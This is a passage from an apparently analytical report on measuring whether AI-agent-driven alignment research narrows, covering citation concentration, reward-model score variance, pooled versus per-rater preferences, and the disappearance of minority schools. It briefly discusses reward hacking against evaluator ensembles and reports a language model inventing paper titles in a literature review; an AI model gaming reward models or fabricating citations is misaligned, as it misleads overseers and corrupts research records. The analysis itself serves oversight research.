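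The models' citations also expressed disagreement less often. The researchers classified 19% of the human citations as contrasting, compared with 11–17% of the models'. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting only 35–51% of the time, and it endorsed the work it cited 12–31% of the time. Giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed the tone of its citations. Liu and colleagues do not report whether search reduced the model's tendency to cite popular papers.

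Evidence from working scientists suggests the opposite. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified likely AI users from the wording of their abstracts and tracked their references before and after adoption. Compared with non-users, adopters shifted towards citing work that was about four months newer and 2.3% less cited, and they cited more books. The data end in June 2024, and adopters may have differed from other scientists in ways the study could not measure.

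The studies may disagree because a model that recalls references from memory cites famous ones, while a person with an AI search tool can find obscure ones and decide whether to use them. A research agent could behave either way. The organizers could find out which by repeating Liu and colleagues' test with their own agents, with and without search, on alignment papers from each school.

### When citations become the reward

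Citations can also shape research directly when they are used to train AI models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had significantly more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for picking the paper with more citations. The larger version reached 83% accuracy on papers published after its training data ended. It also picked the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, though it was trained only on citations.

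Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as the reward model for an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads a paper and proposes a group of $G$ follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if idea $o_i$ beats idea $o_j$ and 0 if it loses. In a group of eight, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 0.71. Training then makes ideas like the winners more likely. Three other language models picked the trained generator's idea over the original model's in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried out the ideas to see if they worked.

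Concentration could enter this system at two points, because the reward predicts citations and the starting papers were already highly cited. The main results cover the quality of the ideas but not their variety, and Tong and colleagues leave better recognition of "distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work.

Matching pairs by field stops the judge from scoring papers higher because their field is popular, but a broad category such as machine learning could contain every school of alignment research. Suppose each submission cites ten papers from the previous year, all from its own school. If iterative alignment grows from 40 submissions to 60, the 40 older papers receive an average of 15 citations each. If agent foundations shrinks from 10 to 5, its 10 older papers receive an average of 5. A judge trained on these pairs would tend to favour iterative alignment even if the two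 schools' work were equally good. The judge's rewards would then help iterative alignment grow further, and the next round of citations would seem to confirm the judge's scores. Pairing papers only within a school would remove this advantage.

A programme that rewards predicted citations can't treat concentration as an independent warning sign, because a rise might only show that the training worked. The organizers would need to calculate concentration separately, using citations made by people outside the programme, ideally including the members of a reference panel.

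### Citations in alignment research

Much alignment research appears on forums and company websites, including Leike's essay and Anthropic's accounts of its own agents. Standard citation databases probably miss many of the links between these pages. The organizers could collect the links themselves, but links in forum posts can also point to events or jokes, so someone would have to pick out the ones that cite sources.

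*From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found that citations were more unequal among preprints than among journal articles. A threshold for citation concentration based on journal articles could therefore falsely signal narrowing in a field that relies on preprints.

Citations also accumulate slowly. Kozlowski and colleagues counted them over periods of two to ten years, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents finished a project in 48 hours. More than 300 such projects could run in sequence before a two-year count was complete. Citations between agents would arrive sooner, but they would reflect the agents' habits, which the indicator is supposed to check.

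Agents can also add references with almost no effort. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a sharp rise in references to papers that do not exist, with the steepest growth beginning in 2024. Authors who leave such references in are probably not reading everything they cite. Real references can distort the measures too. In the last row of the earlier table, adding one token citation to each of the forty neglected papers cuts the Gini coefficient from 0.73 to 0.51, even if no one read those papers before citing them.

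### Citations between schools

The share of citations that cross between schools is closer to what the organizers want to know. Four schools that each cite only their own classics could have a modest Gini coefficient even though none engages with the others' criticisms.

This share also needs a baseline that accounts for the size of each school. If authors ignored schools when choosing references, the share would equal the chance that two random submissions come from different schools. That chance falls from 70% to 48% as iterative alignment grows from 40 submissions to 70. A fall in the observed share from 28% to 19% would therefore not be a sign that authors had become more insular, because both figures are about 40% of the baseline.

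A rise in cross-school citation can also be ambiguous. It happens when schools test each other's claims, but also when agent foundations starts to adopt iterative alignment's standard papers and isn't cited in return. The organizers should therefore report citations in each direction for every pair of schools. They should also report human and AI authors separately. Among citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a network of co-authors, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7–10% of the time, while models did so less than 2% of the time. Agents might cite other schools more often simply because they have no colleagues to favour.

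Critical citations, in which one school disputes another's work, would be the most informative, but they are also the kind that Liu and colleagues' models tended to soften. There would also be few of them. If the ten monthly submissions from agent foundations made ten references each, with 28% going to other schools and 19% of those being critical, the organizers would have about five critical citations to count each month.

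## What does a shrinking spread of reward-model scores mean?

A programme that trains its agents with a reward model scores every candidate output, so it has plenty of scores to track. If the scores bunch together, the research may be becoming more uniform, but it's also possible that the reward model no longer scores good work above bad, or that someone changed the scale. A shrinking spread is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence of homogenization. Nobody appears to have tracked this spread in alignment research, so the evidence below comes mostly from chatbot training and mathematical proofs.

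### Three quantities that share a name

Researchers use "variance" for three things. Reward variance is the spread of one reward model's scores across different outputs. Model disagreement is the spread of several reward models' scores for the same output. Preference spread is how much people differ in the value they place on the same output. An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, which averages over these differences between people.

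Suppose one rater from each school scores the earlier paper on deception benchmarks, and the scores are 5, 3, 2 and 2. All four raters give a second paper a 3. Both papers average 3, so a reward model that predicted the averages perfectly would give both a 3, and so would any equally accurate copy. Reward variance and model disagreement would both be zero, even though the raters disagree sharply about the first paper.

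### Why reward variance matters for training

Reward variance has a precise definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For a request $x$, an AI system $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn at random from the system:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

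If half the outputs score 2 and half score 4, the variance is 1. The outputs come from the system in training, so the variance depends on that system as much as on the reward model. A reward model may be very good at distinguishing a careful proof from nonsense, but that ability adds nothing to the variance if the system never writes either.

Training of this kind adjusts the system to raise its average score. When reward variance is low, small adjustments barely change the average, so there is little signal about which adjustments to make. Razin and colleagues call this a flat objective. They prove that as the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement rises at least in proportion to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time, and the actual time may be longer.

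This holds however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy is the share of output pairs that the model puts in the right order. A model that scores three proposals 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 may have ordered them correctly, but the differences are so small that they give training almost no signal.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model with several reward models and used a stronger reward model's scores as the "true" quality. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, which gave it a reward variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ordered 59–66% of the language model's own outputs correctly. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality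 correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs, though these correlations are rough because they come from so few reward models.

High variance is not a sign of health either. When training continued for long enough with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. The one with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest variance for every language model they tried, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best results. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. The organizers of the hypothetical programme therefore can't rely on one fixed healthy level of reward variance, because updating the agents changes the baseline even if the reward model stays the same.

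The effect of a small spread also depends on the training method. Gu and colleagues used a method that compares each candidate idea with others written for the same request, so the generator learns nothing from a group with identical scores. Relatedly, *MMR1* (2025) derives that the expected progress on a request is at least proportional to its reward variance. But common versions of the group-comparison method divide each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. In the hypothetical programme, the reward model had learned a 0.3-point advantage for iterative alignment over agent foundations. If the other differences between candidates have a standard deviation of 1, that advantage equals 0.3 standard deviations. If that standard deviation shrinks to 0.4 and the advantage stays the same, it equals 0.75. A falling spread could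 then strengthen the tilt towards the largest school.

### Four reasons for a fall

The worrying explanation is that the outputs have become alike, as they did when Ye and Benton's training runs ended in mode collapse.

The reward model may instead have stopped distinguishing between outputs. This could happen if the organizers retrain it on ratings from people who now give almost everything a 6 or a 7. It can also happen when they merge several criteria into one score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured this effect on a frozen language model, sampling 16 responses to each request. The combined score had an average variance of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for separate categories such as following instructions. Because the language model was frozen, the difference comes from the scoring method alone.

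Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so halving the scores cuts the variance to a quarter. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and the organizers should do the same after every retraining.

Finally, the spread may have shrunk because quality has risen to near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores that average 3 can have a variance of up to 4. If the average rises to 4.8, the variance cannot exceed $(5 - 4.8)(4.8 - 1) = 0.76$. The agents may still be producing varied work that the scale cannot distinguish.

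### A two-by-two test

The organizers can narrow down the cause by keeping a copy of the old reward model. They then use both the old and new models to score the archived proposals and the current month's outputs. The table shows invented results for five possible explanations of a fall in variance from 1.00 to 0.25 in routine monitoring.

| Explanation | Old model, archived set | Old model, current outputs | New model, archived set | New model, current outputs |
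|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs have become alike | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quality has reached the ceiling | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| New model distinguishes less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New model halves every score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outputs are more alike and new model distinguishes less | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The test separates changes in the outputs from changes in the reward model, but it can't distinguish between the two possible explanations for each. If the outputs have changed, the organizers should check the average score. An average near the top of the scale suggests a ceiling, and raters can then compare pairs of high-scoring outputs to see whether they still differ in quality. If the reward model has changed, the organizers can plot its scores for the archived set against the old model's. If the scores have simply been rescaled, the points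 lie on a straight line.

An old reward model can also give a false alarm. If agents move into an area that it was not trained to score, it may give all the new work similar scores. Its score variance would then be low on current outputs and high on the archived set, which would look like homogenization, even though the new model might still separate the current outputs well. The topic and method indicators can help determine whether the outputs have actually become more alike.

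For this comparison, the archived set must stay out of the new model's training data, or the model may tell those proposals apart by remembering them. Both sets should contain a similar mix of requests, since easy and hard requests can produce different scores. The organizers should also train several copies of the new model, because training results vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward models trained on the same data to measure how much their scores for the same response vary. The number of proposals also limits how small a change the comparison can detect. With 60 proposals and roughly bell-shaped scores, a true variance of 1.00 would usually give an estimate between about 0.65 and 1.4, so a fall to 0.25 would stand out but a fall to 0.80 would not.

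### When several reward models agree

The usual measure of model disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, defines it for $K$ models as

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_k(x,y) - \bar{r}(x,y)\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is their average score. Falling disagreement may look reassuring, but it only means that the models make fewer errors of their own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate those individual errors from errors that all the models share. Averaging the scores reduces individual errors but leaves shared errors untouched, and shared errors create no disagreement.

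Suppose the programme uses four reward models whose individual errors each have a variance of 0.8 and whose shared error has a variance of 0.1. The error variance of their average score is $0.1 + 0.8/4 = 0.3$. Later the organizers retrain all four on ratings from a narrower group of experts, and the individual variance falls to 0.2 while the shared variance rises to 0.6. Disagreement, measured as $u^2$, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 on average, but the error variance of the average score rises from 0.3 to $0.6 + 0.2/4 = 0.65$, and the effective number of independent models falls from 3 to 1.2.

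Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If all four models rate benchmark-based work a point higher than other work, they may share a bias, or the work may be a point better. The scores would be the same in both cases. An outside measure of quality can help, but random error in that measure cannot be distinguished from a shared error in the models. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact check with a separate judge, but the fuzzy tasks in alignment research have no exact check. A reference panel could supply one of the measures, though its members might share some of the reward models' assumptions.

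### What an averaged score hides

A single score can even favour work that nobody values much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of readers. It gives a number for how much each group values each length.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
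| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but standard training on comparisons ranks them first. A comparison records which output a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so group C's mild preference counts as much as the strong preferences of the others. Under the usual model of how people choose, medium summaries would win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. A pooled reward model for alignment research could similarly favour work that no school considers important.

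*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for acceptable responses that are discarded when only one winner is chosen. Twenty people in Malaysia judged AI responses to 107 requests on locally contested subjects, with three people judging the same three responses to each request. For 79% of requests, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would give a similar result, about 80%. The 79% figure shows that choosing one winner discards many acceptable responses, but not that those responses represent distinct points of view. The evidence for distinct points of view comes from the participants' written reasons.

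### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not recover the preference spread. Suppose raters choose proposal B over proposal A 50% of the time overall. Each rater may choose B half the time, or the raters may form two equal groups, one choosing B 90% of the time and the other 10%. We can distinguish these cases only by having the same people judge the pair again.

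| Raters | Choices for B | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All torn | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two camps | 50% | 50% | 18% |

Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual statistical methods cannot consistently estimate this spread from anonymous comparisons. Their proof covers M-estimators, which choose the estimate that gives the smallest total loss over the data. Most machine-learning methods work this way. Let $p_u$ be the probability that rater $u$ chooses B, and $\bar{p}$ its average over all raters. For a candidate estimate $V$ of the spread, a method assigns a loss $\rho_B(V)$ to each record in which B won and $\rho_A(V)$ to each in which A won. With enough data, the average loss approaches

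$$\bar{p}\,\rho_B(V) + (1 - \bar{p})\,\rho_A(V)$$

Only the raters' average remains in the data. The method must therefore give the same estimate whether each rater is torn or the raters are split into two camps, whatever loss it uses, so it is wrong in at least one of these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves more generally that no test on data of this kind can tell such populations apart.

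Linking judgements by the same person restores the missing information. If raters judge independently each time, the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks B twice is the average of $p_u^2$. In the two camps, this is $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$. Subtracting $\bar{p}^2 = 0.25$ leaves 0.16, the variance of $p_u$. If all raters are torn, the variance is zero. Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked judgements of different pairs, then use it to predict what would happen if the pair were the same, so raters don't all have to judge the same pair twice.

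They then convert the result from probabilities to reward scores, but the conversion is approximate. For camps that choose B 60% and 40% of the time, it gives a variance of 0.16, which is almost exactly right. When the camps are more divided, choosing B 90% and 10% of the time, it understates the variance, giving 2.6 when the true value is 4.8.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest the simpler check of subtracting how often raters disagree with themselves from how often they disagree with one another. In the two camps, that gap is 32 percentage points. The calculation resembles the earlier comparison of same-school and different-school raters. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that an even split could come from people who have no preference but must choose, so raters should be able to abstain. That option would be useful when someone from agent foundations has to compare two interpretability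 papers. Raters who remember their first answer may simply repeat it when asked again, which would exaggerate the lasting disagreement.

Each person may not need to make many repeated comparisons, at least for a related problem. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to find which options people value most on average. One comparison per person can be too few even with unlimited people, but with a good method, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Ordinary data collection may not provide even a few comparisons per person. In one large public dataset of votes on chatbot answers, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and not necessarily on the same question.

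The organizers should therefore store every judgement with a code for the rater and the school recorded for that rater at the start, because they cannot recover individual ratings from an average later. They should also ask raters to repeat some judgements. Access to these records should be limited, since only two raters come from agent foundations and that label almost identifies them. No such records exist for a reward model trained on citations, because its data never included individual raters.

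### Reward models that keep the spread

One alternative is a reward model that predicts both an average value and a spread for each output. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a model in which the chance that output 1 beats output 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the average value of an output, $s$ is its spread, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels, one for whether an output clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 2 and 4, and an output clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its average is 4 and its spread is 2. If the probabilities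 are instead 98% and 50%, the average is still 4 but the spread is 1.

Fang and colleagues tested three versions of this method on four datasets in which people or AI judges had split their votes. With one of the datasets, an ordinary reward model trained on the vote shares reached 71.7% accuracy on a standard benchmark, and the new versions reached 78.4% to 82.1%. But on another benchmark, one of the new versions scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. The bar labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the learned spread may not match human disagreement. The programme would need its own raters to supply the labels.

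Keeping the spread of scores does not protect minority schools if the programme then penalizes papers with a large spread. Fang and colleagues got better chatbot answers by choosing the response whose low-percentile score was highest, which penalizes responses with a large spread. Suppose a contested paper has an average score of 4 and a spread of 2, while a safer one has an average of 3.5 and a spread of 1. At about the 16th percentile they score 2 and 2.5, so this rule selects the safer paper. In alignment research, it would favour work that no school strongly objects to.

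A separate reward model for each researcher keeps more information because it shows who values what. Gu and colleagues tested each researcher's model on the other researchers' ratings. The table gives the share of idea pairs that each model ordered correctly, for a selection of the models.

| Ratings to predict | Model of PhD researcher 1 | Model of PhD researcher 2 | Model of Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
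| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

The two human researchers' models were nearly interchangeable, while the model of Claude's ratings predicted either person's ratings poorly. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because only the models of AI raters were given the literature review for each request. The organizers could build the same table with one reward model per school and update it regularly. If each school's model came to predict the other schools' ratings as well as its own school's, the schools' tastes would be converging.

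Separate reward models may not keep the agents' output varied if the rest of the training is shared. Gu and colleagues also used a single AI judge to mark down ideas for weaknesses such as low novelty or low feasibility. In tests of the generator trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings, Terra chose the full system's ideas over those of a version without this judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, but over those of a version without the personal reward model in only 51. In this case, the shared judge affected the results more than the personal reward model did.

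The smallest school, agent foundations, would also supply very little data. Its two raters would produce 20 ratings a month between them, so they would need more than eight years to match the 2,000 that each of Gu and colleagues' researchers supplied.

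## What can the disappearance of minority-school submissions show?

A school can shrink until it no longer submits work. In the hypothetical programme, agent foundations would probably be the first to disappear. A long gap in submissions is good evidence that a school has stopped submitting to the programme, but it comes late and doesn't show whether the researchers gave up, moved elsewhere or finished their work. Falling numbers of newcomers, and of authors who submit again after a rejection, can be an earlier sign. Existing counts of alignment researchers are too rough to support this indicator, so the main evidence below comes from British economics and American biomedical research.

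### Where a school can thin out

The programme's submissions have so far all come from AI agents. If it also took papers from human researchers, each submitting one a year, the organizers could count how many people join each school, how many submit a paper, how many have one accepted and how many submit again after a rejection.

A school's acceptance rate, the obvious test of fairness, can improve even as the school collapses. Suppose the raters accept half the papers from other schools but only 6 of 24 from agent foundations. The next year, all six successful authors submit again, but only 4 of the 18 rejected authors do, and nobody new joins. If the raters accept five of these ten papers, the school's acceptance rate has doubled from 25% to 50% and now matches that of the other schools. But its submissions have fallen by 58%, and most of the remaining authors are those whose work already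 suited the raters.

The resubmission rate would have exposed the problem sooner. Only 22% of the rejected authors resubmitted, which would stand out if the figure in other schools were 60%. The organizers should compare resubmission rates among authors who received similar scores, because people are right to abandon weak papers.

A school may stop attracting newcomers even earlier. If a school of ten people loses 20% of its members a year and recruits nobody, it will still have about five after three years, so its submissions will shrink only gradually. The organizers could count the school's new PhD students, or applicants to training programmes who name it as their first choice. These counts are small enough to vary a lot by chance. If two people normally join each year, a year with no newcomers will happen about 14% of the time. The counts also miss people who consider joining but choose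 another school. Once a school has stopped submitting, only planted test papers could show how raters would treat its work.

### How long a silence has to last

Conservation biologists rarely see the last member of a species die, so they infer extinction from how long the species has gone unseen. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* traces the general idea to palaeobiologists and credits Andrew Solow with bringing it into conservation biology in 1993. The same calculation works for submissions from a minority school.

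If a school submits at a constant average rate, each submission is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period of observation. The chance that one submission falls within the first $t$ months of a period of $T$ months is $t/T$. For $n$ independent submissions, the chance that all of them do is

$$p = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

A small $p$ means the absence of submissions since month $t$ would be unlikely if the rate had not changed. The table assumes the last submission arrived in month 18.

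| Submissions in the first 18 months | Chance of silence until month 24 | Silence needed for the chance to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 20 months |
| 12 | 0.03 | 5 months |
| 36 | under 0.001 | 1.6 months |

The test is therefore weakest for the smallest schools, which are the most likely to vanish. The chance that a school still exists also depends on what else the organizers know about it, so $p$ is not that chance.

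The calculation treats submissions as independent, but researchers work in groups and write for deadlines. If the twelve submissions came from four groups that each sent three papers at once, the evidence is closer to that from four independent submissions than from twelve. The organizers should also adjust the threshold for the number of schools. Testing ten small schools at the 0.05 level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

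The assumption of a constant earlier rate is a bigger problem. Suppose the school's rate of submission had been halving every six months. Each submission then has a 93% chance of falling in the first 18 of 24 months, so the chance that all twelve do is 0.44 instead of 0.03. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) gives a version of the test for declining rates and applies it to sightings of the black-footed ferret. Solow and Roberts propose another that assumes very little about the earlier rate, and try it on nine species of Mauritian orchid. Whether the school has disappeared or is still declining matters less for the programme than it would for a species, because the organizers should act on the decline before submissions stop.

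Even a careful search can miss something that still exists. People found no trace of a Seychelles snail after 1997, despite exhaustive surveys in 2005 and 2006, but it turned up in 2014. The organizers can ask researchers directly, so they should contact a school that stops submitting before they conclude that it has disappeared.

### Heterodox economics in Britain

The best-documented disappearance of a minority school from a rated field is that of heterodox economics, which works outside mainstream theory, in Britain. Under the Research Assessment Exercise, panels of academics graded university departments on the publications they submitted. From 1992, the grades determined how the funding bodies distributed more than 90% of their research money. Lee, Pham and Gu (2012), in *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, followed heterodox economists through four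 rounds of the exercise. Heterodox work made up 3.2% of the 1992 economics submissions they could examine, 2.6% of those in 2001 and 1.0% in 2008.

They also counted where heterodox economists worked.

| Workplace | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments with a research grade | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| Other economics departments | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
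| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The number of heterodox economists in graded departments fell by 60%, but their total number fell by only 12%. Submissions followed a similar pattern. Across all subject panels, heterodox submissions fell from 185 in 2001 to 157 in 2008, while the share that went to panels other than economics rose from 61% to 83%. The economics panel therefore received about 73 in 2001 and 27 in 2008. Most of the school was by then outside the economics panel's coverage, and many of its members had moved to other kinds of department. An observer who saw only that panel would have greatly overestimated the loss of researchers. The move was still a real loss to economics, because economists in a business school have less say in how economics departments hire and teach.

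The number of heterodox economists in graded departments may have fallen partly because the number of graded departments fell, from 38 in 1996 to 28 in 2008. Some of these economists could have left the graded category without changing jobs. But the average number per graded department also fell, from about 2.2 to 1.2.

Lee and colleagues argue that the raters' standards drove the change by shaping hiring. Of 30 assessors, 28 were mainstream economists. Many economists believed the panel favoured a published list of 27 core journals, and departments began recruiting people who could publish in them. The share of submissions from those journals rose from 18% in 1992 to 39% in 2008. The correlation between a department's share and its grade was 0.74 in 1992 and 0.88 in 2008, though the two figures use different types of correlation. Departments also helped nominate future assessors through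 the Royal Economic Society, completing a feedback loop much like the one in the hypothetical programme. This loop operated without AI or a ban on heterodox work.

Universities did much of the selection before any assessor saw a paper. In 2014, under the Research Excellence Framework that replaced the earlier exercise, they submitted only 54% of their economics lecturers, according to *Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK*. A missing submission may therefore reflect a manager's guess about how assessors would rate the work more than the author's own choice.

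The causal claim is disputable. Lee and colleagues do not compare Britain with a country that had no such exercise, so heterodox economics might have declined anyway. They also decided which work counted as heterodox, and Times Higher Education's *REF 'risks narrowing economics'* (2013) notes that Lee identifies as a heterodox economist. Universities may have moved economists between panels to get better grades, and *Research assessment and the hollowing out of the economics discipline* investigates whether results in one round were related to the choice of panel in the next. But LSE's *The REF's singular focus on excellence limits academic diversity* (2021) describes findings from the 2014 round that agree with Lee and colleagues. It also calls economics an extreme case because the line between mainstream and heterodox work is unusually rigid. Alignment researchers move between schools more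 easily, which would make a similar decline harder to measure.

The counts also don't show that British economics got worse. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* found that Britain produced 12% of a set of 450 world-leading articles in 2008–2014, up from 10% in 2001–2008. The rise is only nine articles, which chance could explain. The measure also relies on citations, so in a field dominated by the mainstream, it partly reflects mainstream economists' judgments of their own work.

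### Researchers who never enter

While the economics case involves people who left, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied people who had stayed away. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently led research. For comparison, it matched these subfields with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

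After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the baseline, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the rise offset the fall. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Among people who had not co-authored with the star, papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while papers in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

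Few of the stars had been in a position to reject anyone. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a funding panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure and chose to work on something else. Acceptance rates can't measure this loss, because the missing papers never reached a reviewer.

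The study offers some evidence that a narrowed field can sometimes open up again. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 22% where the existing work was loosely related and by 7% where it was tightly focused. They did not rise detectably where relatively many of the star's collaborators sat on funding panels. These comparisons are imprecise, and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

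Alignment research may also lack the outsiders who made the recovery possible. The newcomers were mostly established scientists who moved from neighbouring subfields, and their total output did not increase. They brought newer ideas to the subfield's existing questions, which is a smaller change than reviving a school that rejects those questions. If the people who understand agent foundations have all left, there may be no one in neighbouring subfields who can replace them. A programme can also keep training its agents on the same assumptions indefinitely, whereas a dominant scientist eventually retires or dies.

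### Counts of alignment researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates the staff of about 70 technical organizations, comes closest to recording a disappearance in alignment research. Under agent foundations, it lists eight people at three smaller groups and ten at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical entry ends in 2024. MIRI reappears that year in a separate list under advocacy. On these figures, agent foundations lost more than half its staff while the field grew by about 21% a year, and it now has 8 of the field's roughly 604 people. This happened before AI agents were running whole alignment projects, so AI-produced research is an unlikely cause. A monitor that started in 2025 would have used the reduced staff count as its baseline.

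The analysis cannot detect a gradual decline. Its author guessed each organization's size from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and assumed it had stayed the same since the organization's founding. A school can therefore shrink in the data only when an entire organization closes.

Arb Research's 2025 review lists 10 outputs under agent foundations and 44 under sparse coding, an interpretability technique. It gives no staff estimate for agent foundations and estimates 1–10 people for natural abstractions, a related theoretical agenda. A group could shrink from eight people to two without changing that entry. Even an exact count of outputs would be a weak warning sign. A school that averages ten papers a year will produce five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, so a one-year drop by half would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

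Comparing years is harder because the reviewers changed how they searched. *Methodology*, their account of how they compiled the review, reports about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The number rose partly because they "looked harder". They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have raised 200 links to only about 290 in two years. If a school had ten links in both 2023 and 2025, its share would have fallen from 5% to 1.25%, even if nobody had left it.

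A search can also miss existing work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no company papers on topics such as multi-agent safety, but an earlier version had to be corrected because faulty code had excluded some relevant papers. The organizers should check a sample by hand before they treat a low count as a warning.

None of these sources can support the indicator as it stands. They would be more useful if someone kept the same list of researchers, asked each one every year which school they belonged to and what they were working on, and recorded newcomers separately. *Methodology* describes a practice worth copying: separating agendas that are active but published nothing that year from those known to be inactive. For most of these agendas, the reviewers asked the people involved whether the review had missed any work.

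### Who decides what belongs to a school

People outside a minority school often choose the labels for its work. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an agent foundations researcher corrected the research group's name, one of the problems the reviewers thought the work addressed, and their description of its outlook. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) says its list is probably biased towards familiar research areas. People who know a minority school less well may give it fewer categories or file its work under a larger school.

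Labelling with language models does not remove this problem. Arb's reviewers used a language model to sort links into agendas in 2025, but found systematic omissions and reclassified the links by hand. Errors still got through. A commenter on the review from the research company AE Studio reported that the three papers listed under its agenda had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique did not exist. The safest approach is to let researchers choose their own label, have someone outside the school assign one independently, and publish both counts.

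Labels can also disappear when schools merge. If two groups of five researchers combine, the number of schools falls by one, but nobody has left. Arb's reviewers split and merged agendas during their work and describe the resulting list as specific to that year. As with topics, keeping the old list alongside the new one would let the organizers distinguish a merger from the loss of a school.

A school may also end because it answered its main question or found that a central assumption was false. Submission counts can't distinguish this from discouragement, but it can help to ask the people who leave what they will work on next, whether they still think the question matters, and whether they would return if funding or raters changed. If most still believe in the work but expect raters to reject it, the decline is more worrying than if they have changed their minds. It is best for the organizers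 to ask soon after people leave, because those who have built new careers may give a simpler reason than the true one.

### Papers without people

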